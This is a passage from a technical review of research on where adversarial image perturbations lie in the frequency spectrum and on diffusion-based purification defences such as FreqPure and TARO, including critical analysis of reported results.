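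For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model, the largest values were at high frequencies, but for TinyImageNet and ImageNet models they were already at low and middle frequencies. The pattern held for VGG-16, an older convolutional design, and under an ℓ2 attack. It also held when Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and trained new models on the smaller versions, which suggests that image size alone doesn't explain it.

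These gradient maps are an imperfect guide to the frequencies in a perturbation. Maiya and colleagues argue from the chain rule that the transform of the gradient is proportional to that of the perturbation. This is roughly true of a single ℓ2 step, which is a rescaled gradient of the loss, but the argument is weaker for an ℓ∞ attack, which keeps only the gradient's signs and takes many steps. The published maps also use histogram equalisation, which stretches contrast, so they show which frequencies rank higher but not by how much.

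The second measurement is an attack, DCT-PGD, which restricts PGD to a chosen set S of frequencies. At each step it transforms the gradient of the loss, deletes every coefficient outside S and transforms back:

g = D⁻¹(M ⊙ D(∇L)), where M is 1 for frequencies in S and 0 for all others.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The attack then takes a step of size α:

α · sgn(g) under an ℓ∞ limit, or α · g / ‖g‖₂ under an ℓ2 limit.

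(The paper's separate ℓ∞ and ℓ2 rules have M inside the transform, where it would delete pixels. Its general formula has the order shown here.)

Maiya and colleagues attacked each of the 64 DCT frequencies in turn and recorded the model's remaining accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinarily trained models lost the most accuracy to attacks on high frequencies, and adversarially trained models to attacks on low frequencies. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, both kinds of model showed the same overall trend across frequencies, and adversarial training raised accuracy throughout. A version of the test that used AutoAttack and divided the spectrum into 16 bands showed the same pattern.

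As explained in the background, taking signs leaks some low-frequency content into high frequencies. A pure wave reduced to its signs keeps about 81% of its power at the original frequency, so leakage may explain some of a low-frequency attack's success but is unlikely to explain all of it. The ℓ2 version does not leak, but Maiya and colleagues describe an ℓ2 check only for the gradient maps.

Maiya and colleagues also measured how much a model's score for a class changes when one frequency is removed from the picture. Earlier researchers had used this "occlusion score" on CIFAR-10 and concluded that adversarial training shifts a model's sensitivity from high frequencies to low ones. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, Maiya and colleagues found that the scores were skewed towards low frequencies before any adversarial training. They also disputed Wang and colleagues' claim that low-frequency perturbations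 are visible, because people could not see them on the larger datasets.

A difference between datasets seems well supported, but its cause is less clear. The datasets have different pictures and numbers of classes, and Maiya and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but 4/255 on the others. "Low frequency" also means different things on different datasets. If the 64 frequencies are those of a block 8 pixels wide, as in the paper's diagram, the coarsest pattern that isn't flat repeats every 16 pixels, or twice across a CIFAR-10 picture but 14 times across an ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide. A low frequency on ImageNet can therefore be an outline or a coarse texture, much finer than the rough blur that FreqPure preserves on CIFAR-10.

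The broader idea that robustness depends on the frequencies in the data has since appeared in a survey. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affects robustness. They list image frequency among the properties that matter and advise developers to train on a diverse range of frequencies.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Maiya and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared these networks with vision transformers, using an improved version of the blocking test. They passed the clean and attacked versions of each picture through the same low-pass filter, widened the filter in steps, and compared accuracy on the two versions at each width. Both versions lose the same high frequencies, so any gap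 in accuracy must come from the part of the perturbation that the filter lets through.

With four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the gap was close to zero while the filter passed only low frequencies. As the filter passed higher frequencies too, accuracy on attacked pictures climbed to about 40%, because the classifier had more of the picture, and then fell to zero as more of the perturbation got through. With three transformers, the gap was already 10 to 20 percentage points when the filter passed only low and middle frequencies. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with four attacks. They conclude that attacks work through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and through low and middle ones in transformers.

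That summary is slightly oversimplified, because the gap for transformers kept growing quickly as the filter admitted higher frequencies, so those frequencies also carried part of the attack. Chen and colleagues also suggest that just filtering out middle and high frequencies can protect convolutional networks effectively, but the best accuracy this achieved on CIFAR-10 was around 40%.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that convolutional networks were more sensitive than transformers to high-frequency perturbations. Placing convolutional blocks in front of a transformer made it more sensitive to them too, which suggests that convolutions contribute to the weakness.

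On TinyImageNet, Chen and colleagues found that the low-frequency part of an attack did almost no harm to convolutional networks. This seems to conflict with the results of Maiya and colleagues, who found such networks weak at low and middle frequencies on the same dataset. The two groups draw the line between low and middle in different places, and they also test different things. DCT-PGD lets the attacker use the whole perturbation budget inside one band, whereas the filter test takes an unrestricted attack and examines the part that falls in the band. A network could be vulnerable at low frequencies even if ordinary attacks rarely perturb them. The filter test shows what a purifier will face from an attacker who ignores the defence, and DCT-PGD comes closer to what a better-informed attacker could do.

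### How training changes the perturbation

Of the three influences, training has the most consistent evidence, at least on CIFAR-10. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) observed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that perturbations against ordinarily trained models lean towards high frequencies, and that adversarial training concentrates them in low ones.

Most of their evidence concerns random changes. They added single waves of fixed ℓ2 length to test pictures, one at a time, and mapped the error rate for each frequency. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained model was far more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. When they confined random noise to a 3 × 3 square around the zero frequency, the ordinary model made fewer than half as many errors as the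 adversarially trained one.

On CIFAR-10, FreqPure constrains the phases of exactly those nine coefficients. This match gives some support for FreqPure's choice when it protects an ordinary classifier, though resisting random noise is much easier than resisting an attack. It also suggests a risk in combining FreqPure with an adversarially trained classifier, which would be weakest in the region that the purifier preserves.

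In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. They compared the Fourier amplitudes of the clean and attacked images and found that they differed mainly at low frequencies.

They then kept only a central 16 × 16 square of the Fourier plane, which discards three quarters of the coefficients, including all the highest frequencies. Clean accuracy fell only from 76.67% to 74.18%, and accuracy under PGD rose only from 43.12% to 46.12%. Removing high frequencies therefore gives this model little protection, because most of the effective perturbation is in the quarter of the coefficients that remains.

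The Carlini-Wagner attack behaved quite differently. Even the lightest filter, which kept a 28 × 28 square, raised accuracy under this attack from 39.78% to 61.06%. The benefit of filtering thus depended on the attack, even with the model and data held fixed. Huang and colleagues do not explain this result. The attack may stop just after the classifier's prediction changes, in which case almost any disturbance could change it back.

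Their abstract describes the differences between clean and adversarial data as mainly low-frequency, but omits that this result comes from an adversarially trained network. The omission makes the claim contradict Yin and colleagues, although the two agree once that condition is included.

Chen and colleagues confirmed the pattern by swapping frequencies between the clean and attacked versions of a picture, a cleaner test than filtering because every picture keeps a full spectrum. The attacked version's middle and high frequencies fooled an ordinary ResNet-18, while its low and middle frequencies fooled an adversarially trained one. Yet for both networks, the attack increased amplitude most, relative to the clean picture, at high frequencies. The frequencies that an attack changes most in proportion to the picture therefore need not be the ones that fool the classifier.

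One of Maiya and colleagues' two objections to this line of work was that the shift from high to low frequencies occurs on CIFAR-10 but not on datasets where models are biased towards low frequencies from the start. This objection is reasonably strong, since both Huang and colleagues' experiment and the swapping test used CIFAR-10.

Maiya and colleagues also objected to Yin and colleagues' claim that training on low-frequency perturbations doesn't make a model robust to them, because it was generalised from non-adversarial noise. When Maiya and colleagues trained on adversarial perturbations confined to low frequencies, they found the opposite.

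This is only partly fair. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. Its accuracy on pictures with the heaviest simulated fog fell from 74% to 46%, but they also state that it became more robust to perturbations along low-frequency waves. The robustness did not transfer to fog, which has structure that random noise with the same spectrum lacks.

### The wavelet-packet study

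Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, argued that dividing frequencies into high and low was too coarse. They used wavelet packets, which split every band, high as well as low, in two at each level, so three levels give eight bands. Each band has a three-letter label, with *a* for the low half of a split and *d* for the high half.

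Zhang and colleagues attacked images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with the fast gradient sign method and PGD, using four convolutional networks. For each band, they computed the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked coefficients, which is 1 if the attack doesn't change the band and falls as the disturbance grows. The lowest averages were in the bands *daa* (0.647) and *dad* (0.692). They took *daa* to be the high half of a low band, and reported in their abstract that significant perturbations lie in "the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands". In their conclusion they reverse this, placing most perturbations in the lower-frequency components of high-frequency bands.

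The numbers fit the second wording better. When a transform splits a band in two, the similarity for the whole band normally lies between those of its halves. The first-level high band, *d*, has a similarity of 0.783. In Zhang and colleagues' diagram, it splits into *ad* (0.927) and *dd* (0.823), which are both higher. If the letters instead record the splits from left to right, as is common in wavelet software, *d* splits into *da* (0.676) and *dd* (0.823), and 0.783 falls between them. Under this reading, all six splits in the table of averages fit the normal pattern.

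On that reading *daa* comes from the high band, and it contains the highest frequencies of all. Keeping every second value of a high band reverses the order of its frequencies, so the half labelled "low" holds the finest detail. Arranged from coarse to fine, the averages are:

| Band | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| aaa (coarsest) | 0.9996 |
| aad | 0.9713 |
| add | 0.9385 |
| ada | 0.8994 |
| dda | 0.8506 |
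| ddd | 0.7702 |
| dad | 0.6915 |
| daa (finest) | 0.6473 |

The similarity falls at every step. A study that seemed to find perturbations in low bands therefore probably shows what Pei and colleagues found, a disturbance that, relative to the image, grows steadily with frequency. It shows this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which suggests the pattern does not depend strongly on the dataset, at least by this measure.

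The stronger evidence for the multi-band view comes from an attack that Zhang and colleagues built using only the model's outputs. It adds small changes to randomly chosen coefficients in selected bands and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the right answer. Against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 95.5% of images when confined to *aaa*, the coarsest band and the one that ordinary attacks disturb least, compared with 82.2% for *dad* and 63.7% for *daa*. Attacking all three together succeeded on 99.5%.

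Two things limit that result. The perturbations were large, with the biggest change to a pixel in the coarsest band averaging 0.12 of the brightness range, nearly four times the usual 8/255. The method also appears to separate frequencies in only one direction, because each split produced two bands, where a two-dimensional transform would produce four. The "coarsest" band may therefore still contain fine detail in the other direction.

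### A test on a vision-language model

The most recent evidence comes from models that answer written questions about pictures. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (February 2026), Wani, Suglia and colleagues attacked one such model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 400 multiple-choice questions from the SEED-Bench benchmark. They ran PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 in three versions: unrestricted, confined to low frequencies and confined to high frequencies.

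Their method applies the frequency restriction after each sign step, whereas DCT-PGD applies it before. This avoids most of the leakage that complicates the results of Maiya and colleagues, since only the final clipping to the perturbation budget can push content out of the band. In plots of the resulting perturbations, the two bands stayed separate.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Prediction flip rate |
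|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted PGD | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High frequencies only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The prediction flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes, whether or not the original answer was right. Wani and colleagues give no formula for the attack success rate with these results. It may be the share of answers that are wrong after the attack. It is unlikely to be the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, because the model answers only about 62% of SEED-Bench questions correctly before the attack.

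The bands are nearly equal by either measure. The success rates for high and low frequencies differ by 13 questions out of 400, and the flip rates differ by three. An attacker limited to low frequencies would have been almost as successful against this model.

This result doesn't show that the model is *equally* vulnerable in both bands. When every version of an attack changes about 95% of the answers, the large budget could be hiding a difference between them that a smaller one might have revealed. Wani and colleagues also report that random noise changed about half of the answers, whether they confined it to low frequencies, confined it to high ones or spread it over the whole spectrum. That is a high baseline for the flip rates. It is also puzzling, because ordinary Gaussian noise changed only 2.9% of the same model's answers in their separate check on 100 pictures from another dataset.

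### The reply from FreqPure's authors

Pei and colleagues, who designed FreqPure, cite Maiya and colleagues among several earlier groups whose work, they say, lacks quantitative analysis and typically does not separate amplitude from phase. Pei and colleagues measured amplitude and phase separately, and they found the upward trend with frequency in every architecture they tried.

The point about phase is correct for Maiya and colleagues, because the cosine transform they use has no phase. The point about quantity is only partly right. Their gradient maps show little more than a ranking, but they also report accuracy under attack at each of 64 frequencies, which is quantitative and arguably closer to what a defender needs to know.

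Pei and colleagues' measurements also do not test the claim they are meant to answer. All their images came from ImageNet, so the measurements cannot show whether datasets differ, and they do not compare ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network. They do cover a transformer, but the finding that the proportional change rises with frequency seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that low and middle frequencies already cause some of the harm.

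Even a tiny percentage change in a strong low-frequency wave is a substantial signal, and a classifier that relies on such waves may respond to it. FreqPure copies low-frequency amplitudes on the assumption that such small percentage changes are harmless. Testing this assumption requires measuring robust accuracy, not just examining spectra. Pei and colleagues measured FreqPure's robust accuracy only on convolutional networks, the family in which low frequencies seem to carry the least of the attack.

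## The case for purifying several frequency bands at once

FreqPure regenerates most of the picture but copies its coarsest waves from an input that an attacker may have altered. The alternative is to exempt no part of the spectrum. Nobody seems to have set out the argument for this in full, but it amounts to the following:

1. In every frequency band, some small perturbation can make a classifier err.
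2. The defender does not know which bands a given attack uses.
3. If a purifier passes a band through unchanged, an attacker can use that band freely.
4. So a purifier should correct every band to some degree.

There is good evidence that attacks can use any frequency band when different types of classifier are considered together. Adversarially trained networks are vulnerable at low frequencies, transformers at low and middle frequencies, and ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 mainly at high frequencies. But a defender usually protects only one classifier. If it is an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, an attacker limited to small perturbations may gain very little from using the lowest frequencies.

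The case for purifying several frequency bands is stronger for attacks that go beyond faint noise. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* notes that earlier defences of this kind purify only the high-frequency band. These defences are unlikely to remove adversarial patches and textures, which contain large blocks of colour.

A defender can attack the classifier before deployment to see which frequencies it is sensitive to. This shows which bands are worth worrying about, though not what a particular attacker will do.

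Preserving a band gives the attacker an open channel only if the classifier responds to changes there that fit within the perturbation budget. Attackers can still use a band after it has been corrected. A blur weakens nearly every frequency, but Carlini and Wagner still attacked successfully through one. A correction is useful if it removes enough of the perturbation to justify the damage to the image. How much it removes depends heavily on the mechanism.

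### Fixed filters

The simplest way to correct every band is to multiply each frequency by a fixed gain between 0 (remove it) and 1 (keep it). If the perturbation were random noise unrelated to the picture, the gain with the smallest average squared error would be the Wiener gain,

g(f) = S(f) / (S(f) + N(f)),

where S(f) is the average power of clean pictures at frequency f and N(f) is the power of the perturbation.

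A 32 × 32 greyscale picture with brightness between 0 and 1 might have a standard deviation of 0.25 across its pixels. Under a Fourier transform that preserves ℓ2 length, its total power, excluding the average brightness, is then 1,024 × 0.25² = 64. If power falls as 1/f², then S(f) = C/f² for some constant C. The sum of 1/f² over the grid's frequencies is about 20.7, so C is 64/20.7, or about 3.09. A perturbation that changes every pixel by 8/255 and spreads its power evenly across frequencies has power N = (8/255)², or about 0.00098, at each frequency.

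The best gain is then 0.9997 at f = 1 and still 0.92 at f = 16, the finest wave along one side. Over the whole grid, about 90% of the perturbation's power gets through. With the steeper exponent of 2.70 that Mao and Li measured on CIFAR-10, the gain at f = 16 drops to about 0.78, and roughly three quarters of the power gets through.

The best linear correction of the lowest frequencies is almost no correction, which counts against the multi-band view. A filter designed to treat every band properly keeps the low band, much as FreqPure does. But the result gives little support to the high-frequency view either. Even at f = 16, the image is about 3.5 times as strong as the perturbation, so a filter strict enough to remove the perturbation also removes the detail.

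Squared error is also the wrong thing to minimise, because it ignores the direction of the perturbation, which the attacker chose for its effect on the classifier. To do better, a purifier needs information about which combinations of waves occur in natural pictures, as well as the typical strength of each wave. A diffusion model learns roughly which combinations occur.

### Noise level as a movable cut-off

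In the same 1/f² model, a wave in the picture has a typical amplitude of √C/f = 1.76/f. Random noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel has amplitude σ at every frequency. The two are equal at

f₀ = 1.76/σ.

A diffusion model mostly keeps the image content well below f₀, where the image is stronger than the noise, and has to generate most of the content well above f₀, where the noise is stronger. DiffPure's setting for CIFAR-10, t* = 0.1, corresponds to σ of about 0.17 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which puts f₀ near 10. Raising σ to 0.5 lowers f₀ to about 3.5.

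The cut-off is soft. If images followed a Gaussian distribution with this spectrum, the best denoiser would again multiply each frequency by a gain, here 1/(1 + (f/f₀)²). The table compares this denoiser with the Wiener filter.

| Frequency | Wiener filter for an 8/255 perturbation | Denoiser at σ = 0.17 | Denoiser at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
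| 8 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

These gains apply to both the picture and the perturbation. Different noise levels therefore act on different bands, but a level high enough to affect the low frequencies also removes everything above them. Halving a perturbation at f = 1 would take a noise level of 1.76, seven times the picture's contrast, and almost nothing else would survive. By this estimate, ordinary diffusion purification is already a soft form of high-frequency-only purification.

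DiffPure's noise is much stronger than a full-budget perturbation, even at low frequencies, so although a low-frequency perturbation survives on average, random variation masks it in any single run. An attacker who averages gradients over many runs can still recover some of what the noise hides. Real images are also not Gaussian. An edge, for example, aligns waves across many frequencies, and a trained denoiser can use such regularities in ways that no set of gains can.

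### TARO: several noise levels in one purifier

If each noise level suits some bands and not others, a purifier might do better by combining several. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, built one that does. The name stands for Temporal Adversarial Rectification Optimization, where "temporal" refers to the time variable of a diffusion model and so to the amount of noise. On CIFAR-10 the purifier starts from the attacked picture and repeats these steps 20 times:

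1. Take a base noise level t from a schedule that falls from 0.25 to 0.
2. Make K copies of the current picture, add a different amount of noise to each, and denoise them all with the same diffusion model. The results run from u₁ (least noise, most detail) to u_K (most noise, smoothest).
3. Combine them into a target: x_target = u_K + Σ γ^(K−j) · (u_j − u_(j+1)), with j running from 1 to K − 1.
4. Move the picture a small step towards the target.

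The version with two levels, TARO-2, uses t for the fine estimate u_f and √(2t) for the coarse estimate u_c. The target simplifies to

x_target = u_c + γ(u_f − u_c) = γu_f + (1 − γ)u_c.

Wesego and Rooshenas reason that the coarse estimate has lost more of the perturbation than the fine one, but has also lost details that identify the object. The difference u_f − u_c contains that detail, and γ sets how much of it to put back. The target is the coarse estimate at γ = 0 and the fine one at γ = 1. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between them. Their main tests use γ = 1.4 with two levels and 1.1 with three.

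TARO divides purification by noise level rather than by explicit frequency bands. It never computes a Fourier or wavelet transform and, unlike FreqPure, does not repeatedly copy any band from the input.

The 1/f² model suggests that the coarse estimate does not remove the low-frequency part of the perturbation. If the noise levels are on the usual scale for this kind of diffusion model, with brightness running from −1 to 1, the crossovers in the first round are near f = 14 for the fine estimate and f = 5 for the coarse one. At γ = 1.4 the coarse estimate has a weight of −0.4, and the combined gain lies between 1.00 and 1.05 for every frequency up to about 6. The target would therefore contain the low frequencies, including the perturbation, at slightly more than their original strength. Real denoisers aren't linear, so the actual gains may differ.

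Wesego and Rooshenas's own test of γ supports the same conclusion. They attacked TARO-2 on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD, averaging gradients over random runs, with perturbation limits of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2). The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| γ | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2, with consistency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.56 | 57.48 | 75.51 |
| 1.0 | 85.93 | 63.40 | 85.28 |
| 1.5 | 87.04 | 69.33 | 89.05 |
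| 2.0 | 79.68 | 72.91 | 86.39 |
| 3.0 | 55.79 | 66.27 | 74.86 |

Without the consistency term, the coarse estimate drops out completely at γ = 1, and TARO-2 still reached 85.93% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. Bringing the coarse estimate back with γ = 1.5 added about one point, which is less than the variation between trials. Giving it a positive weight with γ = 0.5 lowered accuracy by 12 points under ℓ∞ and 6 under ℓ2, and also reduced clean accuracy, even though this setting should correct the lower frequencies more strongly.

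The consistency term made a much bigger difference under ℓ2. It adds the squared distances between the estimates, Σ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², to the loss that the purifier minimises, which favours pictures whose estimates at different noise levels are similar. This is arguably a better use of several levels than the target formula, because a natural picture should look plausible at every scale, and disagreement between scales is a sign that something is wrong with the picture.

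#### How robust TARO is

The main comparison includes two other purifiers that adjust the image step by step. Score-Opt uses a single noise level at each step. AAOpt, an earlier method by Wesego and Rooshenas, adds a model of perturbations, trained on examples of attacks. TARO-2-AA is AAOpt with two noise levels instead of one. All results are for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

| Purifier | PGD, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | AutoAttack, full gradient |
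|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 51.25 | 82.11 | not tested |
| Score-Opt (version O) | 64.96 | 79.09 | 74.22 |
| AAOpt | 85.12 | 86.40 | 85.54 |
| TARO-2 | 88.27 | 69.21 | 71.09 |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91 | 88.19 | 87.50 |

TARO with three levels scored 88.57% under ℓ∞ and 68.86% under ℓ2, so the third level made no clear difference. The consistency term raised TARO-2's score under ℓ2 to 88.99%, the best in that test.

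Plain TARO does worse under the ℓ2 attack than under the ℓ∞ attack, while every other purifier in the table does better under ℓ2. TARO's result is odd because a perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that ℓ2 perturbations are smoother and more spread out, so the coarse estimate corrects them less fully. This explanation fits the observation by Maiya and colleagues that the sign step in ℓ∞ attacks pushes content into high frequencies. If it is right, plain TARO is weak against the smooth perturbations that multi-band purification is supposed to remove.

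The other possibility is that the ℓ∞ attack was too weak. To save computation, the PGD attacks approximated the gradient through all the purifier's rounds with a single step. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack with the complete gradient, TARO-2's accuracy was only 71.09%. AAOpt scored about the same as before and Score-Opt scored higher, so the test was not harder for every method. It used only 128 images, so the sampling error is about 4 points, and its description doesn't name the norm. Even so, 71% is a safer estimate of plain TARO's robustness than 88%. The test did not include the version with the consistency term.

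Complete gradients matter a great deal for purifiers of this type. In each round the purifier computes a gradient of its own loss, so an attacker has to differentiate through a gradient. For a simple update with step size η, the change from one round to the next has the derivative

∂z₍ₜ₊₁₎/∂z₍ₜ₎ = I − η∇²L,

where z is the picture, I is the identity matrix and ∇²L contains the second derivatives of the purifier's loss. Common software discards those second derivatives unless told to keep them, and the attack then runs on incomplete information. Wesego and Rooshenas restored them for CLIPure, a rival purifier with a reported accuracy of 91.1% under AutoAttack, and its accuracy fell to 0.0%.

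They also tested TARO for a similar weakness, because it treats its target as fixed during each step. Removing this shortcut lowered TARO-3's accuracy under the PGD attack only from 88.57% to 87.13%, so its resistance to the attack did not come from the shortcut.

TARO-2-AA is the most robust version, and it also remained robust under a low-frequency attack. But most of its robustness seems to come from AAOpt's model of perturbations. Under the full-gradient AutoAttack, it beats AAOpt by only two percentage points, or two or three images out of 128. The case for combining noise levels therefore depends mostly on the consistency term, which still needs a stronger test.

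### Plain diffusion purification against spectral attacks

Perhaps special handling of bands is unnecessary. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested DiffPure's procedure on perturbations made directly in the Fourier domain. Their attack multiplies each amplitude |X| by a factor δ_mag, shifts each phase φ by δ_phase, and adds an ordinary pixel perturbation δ_pixel:

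x′ = F⁻¹(|X| · δ_mag · exp(i(φ + δ_phase))) + δ_pixel,

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. Multiplying amplitudes suits an attack on low frequencies, where the waves are strong. The attack can use any one of the three parts or combine them. It has no fixed budget. For up to 1,000 steps it looks for a perturbation that raises the classifier's loss while staying close to the original picture in ℓ2 distance.

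Amerehi and Healy attacked three ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-B-16, and Swin-B, a transformer that processes images in local windows. The attacks distorted mainly high frequencies for ResNet-50 and middle to low frequencies for the other two. Without a purifier, ResNet-50 was at most 13% accurate under attack and the others at most 2%. The table gives accuracy in percent after purification with t* = 0.15.

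| Classifier | Clean pictures | Pixel attack | Amplitude attack | Phase attack | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.08 | 64.29 | 67.06 | 67.02 | 64.26 |
| ViT-B-16 | 75.96 | 74.54 | 74.71 | 75.03 | 74.67 |
| Swin-B | 78.83 | 77.31 | 77.34 | 77.41 | 77.25 |

The transformers' scores on purified adversarial images were within two points of their scores on purified clean images. The purifier, which has no settings for particular frequency bands, seems to have undone lower-frequency perturbations more completely than higher-frequency ones.

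The result is less striking because the attacks targeted only the classifier, not the purifier. The penalty on distance also favours perturbations that are only just large enough to work, which are easy to undo. Averaged over the attacks, Amerehi and Healy report 66.21% with purification and 39.53% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. This comparison favours purification, because only the attacks on the adversarially trained network targeted the whole defence.

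The test of different noise levels also suggests that the perturbations were fragile. For a 256 × 256 picture, the 1/f² model predicts that raising t* from 0.1 to 0.15 lowers the crossover from about 65 cycles per side to about 42. With this increase, Swin-B's average accuracy under attack fell from 79.41% to 77.34%, and ViT-B-16's hardly changed. The transformers should have gained the most if the noise had to reach lower frequencies to remove these perturbations. Only ResNet-50, whose perturbations were high-frequency, improved, from 63.44% to 65.58%. The figures for t* = 0.1 come from a single set of 512 pictures, so the differences are rough.

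### Purifiers change different bands

Two purifiers that both remove perturbations may change the spectrum in quite different ways. Some people add adversarial perturbations to pictures of their faces so that image generators cannot learn to imitate them, and a forger may then purify the pictures to remove this protection. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (Li, Zong and colleagues, 2025) compared how much each DCT coefficient varied in 16 × 16 blocks of such pictures before and after purification. Shrinking and enlarging a picture changed mainly the high frequencies, while GridPure, a more advanced purifier, changed the low frequencies significantly.

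Li and colleagues wanted a hidden mark that any purification would break, so that a service could refuse tampered pictures. They could not know which purifier a forger would use, so they placed the mark at randomly chosen frequencies across the whole spectrum. A mark confined to one band would survive a purifier that leaves that band alone. The same reasoning supports multi-band purification, except that there the defender runs the purifier and wants to remove an attacker's perturbation.

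The measurement shows how much a purifier changes each frequency band. It does not show how much of a perturbation the purifier removes from that band, and it did not involve a classifier. GridPure could change low frequencies heavily and still leave the harmful part of a perturbation in place.

### Purifiers with an explicit correction for each band

The most direct test of the multi-band argument would be a purifier that splits the image into frequency bands and corrects each one separately. Few such purifiers exist, and the evidence for them is poor.

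*On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020) describes an early design. It extracts features from the image with convolutional layers and splits them into frequency bands with a wavelet transform. A network then compresses the high-frequency bands to a sixth of their channels and reconstructs them, with the aim of removing the perturbation. One variant adds random noise during compression. Another band, apparently the low-frequency one, is downsampled instead.

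FACE, a defence that Niu and Yang published in 2023, takes a similar approach, downsampling the low frequencies and squeezing the high ones. Although it processes every band, it gave almost no protection when Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, tested it against an attacker who could compute gradients through it. They used CIFAR-10 and 100 steps of AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack. With a ResNet-34 classifier, accuracy was 93.4% on clean pictures and 0.0% under both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 attack. With MobileViT, which mixes convolutions and transformer layers, it was 0.0% under the ℓ∞ attack and 1.3% under the ℓ2 attack.

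*Trans-defense* (2025) takes a less rigid approach. It measured most of the perturbation in the wavelet subbands that hold detail, while the lowest subband was "relatively less affected". Deleting the detail would lower accuracy on clean images, so the method feeds wavelet features and ordinary pixel features into a single denoising network, which learns how to combine them. The network can adjust any band, and the amount of correction for each is not fixed in advance.

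MANI-Pure looks like the best recent candidate for a band-wise method, but its band weights leave the expected noise spectrum flat, and it uses FreqPure's reverse process. It therefore treats bands separately more when measuring than when correcting.

Huang and colleagues also added the method's noise scheme to four existing purifiers, and accuracy under a ten-step ℓ∞ PGD attack rose by 0.85 to 1.76 percentage points, or four to nine of their 512 test pictures. Only one of the explicit band-wise purifiers discussed here has been tested against a long attack with full gradients, and it failed completely. No strong test exists of a band-wise purifier that uses a diffusion model to correct every band.

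### The same idea in training

TaFD (Threat-aware Frequency Decoupling) applies the multi-band idea to adversarial training instead of purification. It addresses the problem that training against one kind of attack can weaken a network against another. Xie and colleagues combine ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, whose perturbations they find at higher frequencies, with five attacks that shift colours or lighting. They describe one of these five, ACE, as making low-frequency colour shifts across the whole picture.

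A small network first predicts which of six groups the attack in an input belongs to. Xie and colleagues formed these groups by clustering attacks with similar spectra. The main network then multiplies the frequencies of its features by a mask learned for the predicted group and processes the result with weights reserved for that group. At each frequency the six masks add up to 1, which divides the spectrum among the groups.

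On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, TaFD averaged 60.2% accuracy over the seven attacks, compared with 54.7% for one ordinary network trained on the average loss over all of them. TaFD had the best average in five of six combinations of dataset and network, and its largest lead was 11.3 points. However, its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack was only 34.4%, far below what specialised adversarial training achieves.

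The frequency masks account for less than half of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, the full system averaged 31.9%, against 26.0% for a version that sends every input down the same path. A version that keeps the separate sets of weights but drops the masks reached 29.4%. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the version without masks did better than the full system, with 15.1% against 13.6%.

TaFD also tests whether a defender can identify the type of attack in an input, and so which bands to treat. When Xie and colleagues let the attacker target both the classifier and the network that predicts the attack type, that network's accuracy at identifying ℓ∞ attacks fell almost to zero. This supports the claim that a defender cannot count on knowing which bands contain the perturbation.

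But the classifier's robust accuracy did not fall. Xie and colleagues attribute this partly to the attacker having to reshape the perturbation's spectrum to fool the guessing network, which makes the perturbation less harmful to the classifier. They also note that the attack used one budget for two goals, and that a better-balanced version might have done more damage.

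## How to measure where a perturbation lies

The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Pei and colleagues plot how much an attack changes each frequency relative to the image's existing content at that frequency. Maiya and colleagues confine an attack to one frequency and record how often the classifier still answers correctly. A frequency can score high on one measure and low on the other.

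Let X(u, v) be the Fourier transform of the clean picture and D(u, v) the transform of the perturbation alone. Researchers use three measures:

- **Energy** is the perturbation's own power, |D|², either averaged over the coefficients in a band or added up.
- **Relative size** is |D| / |X|, the perturbation's amplitude as a share of the picture's amplitude at the same frequency.
- **Effect** is the change in the classifier's accuracy when the perturbation contains only one band, or everything except that band.

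### Equal energy, unequal damage

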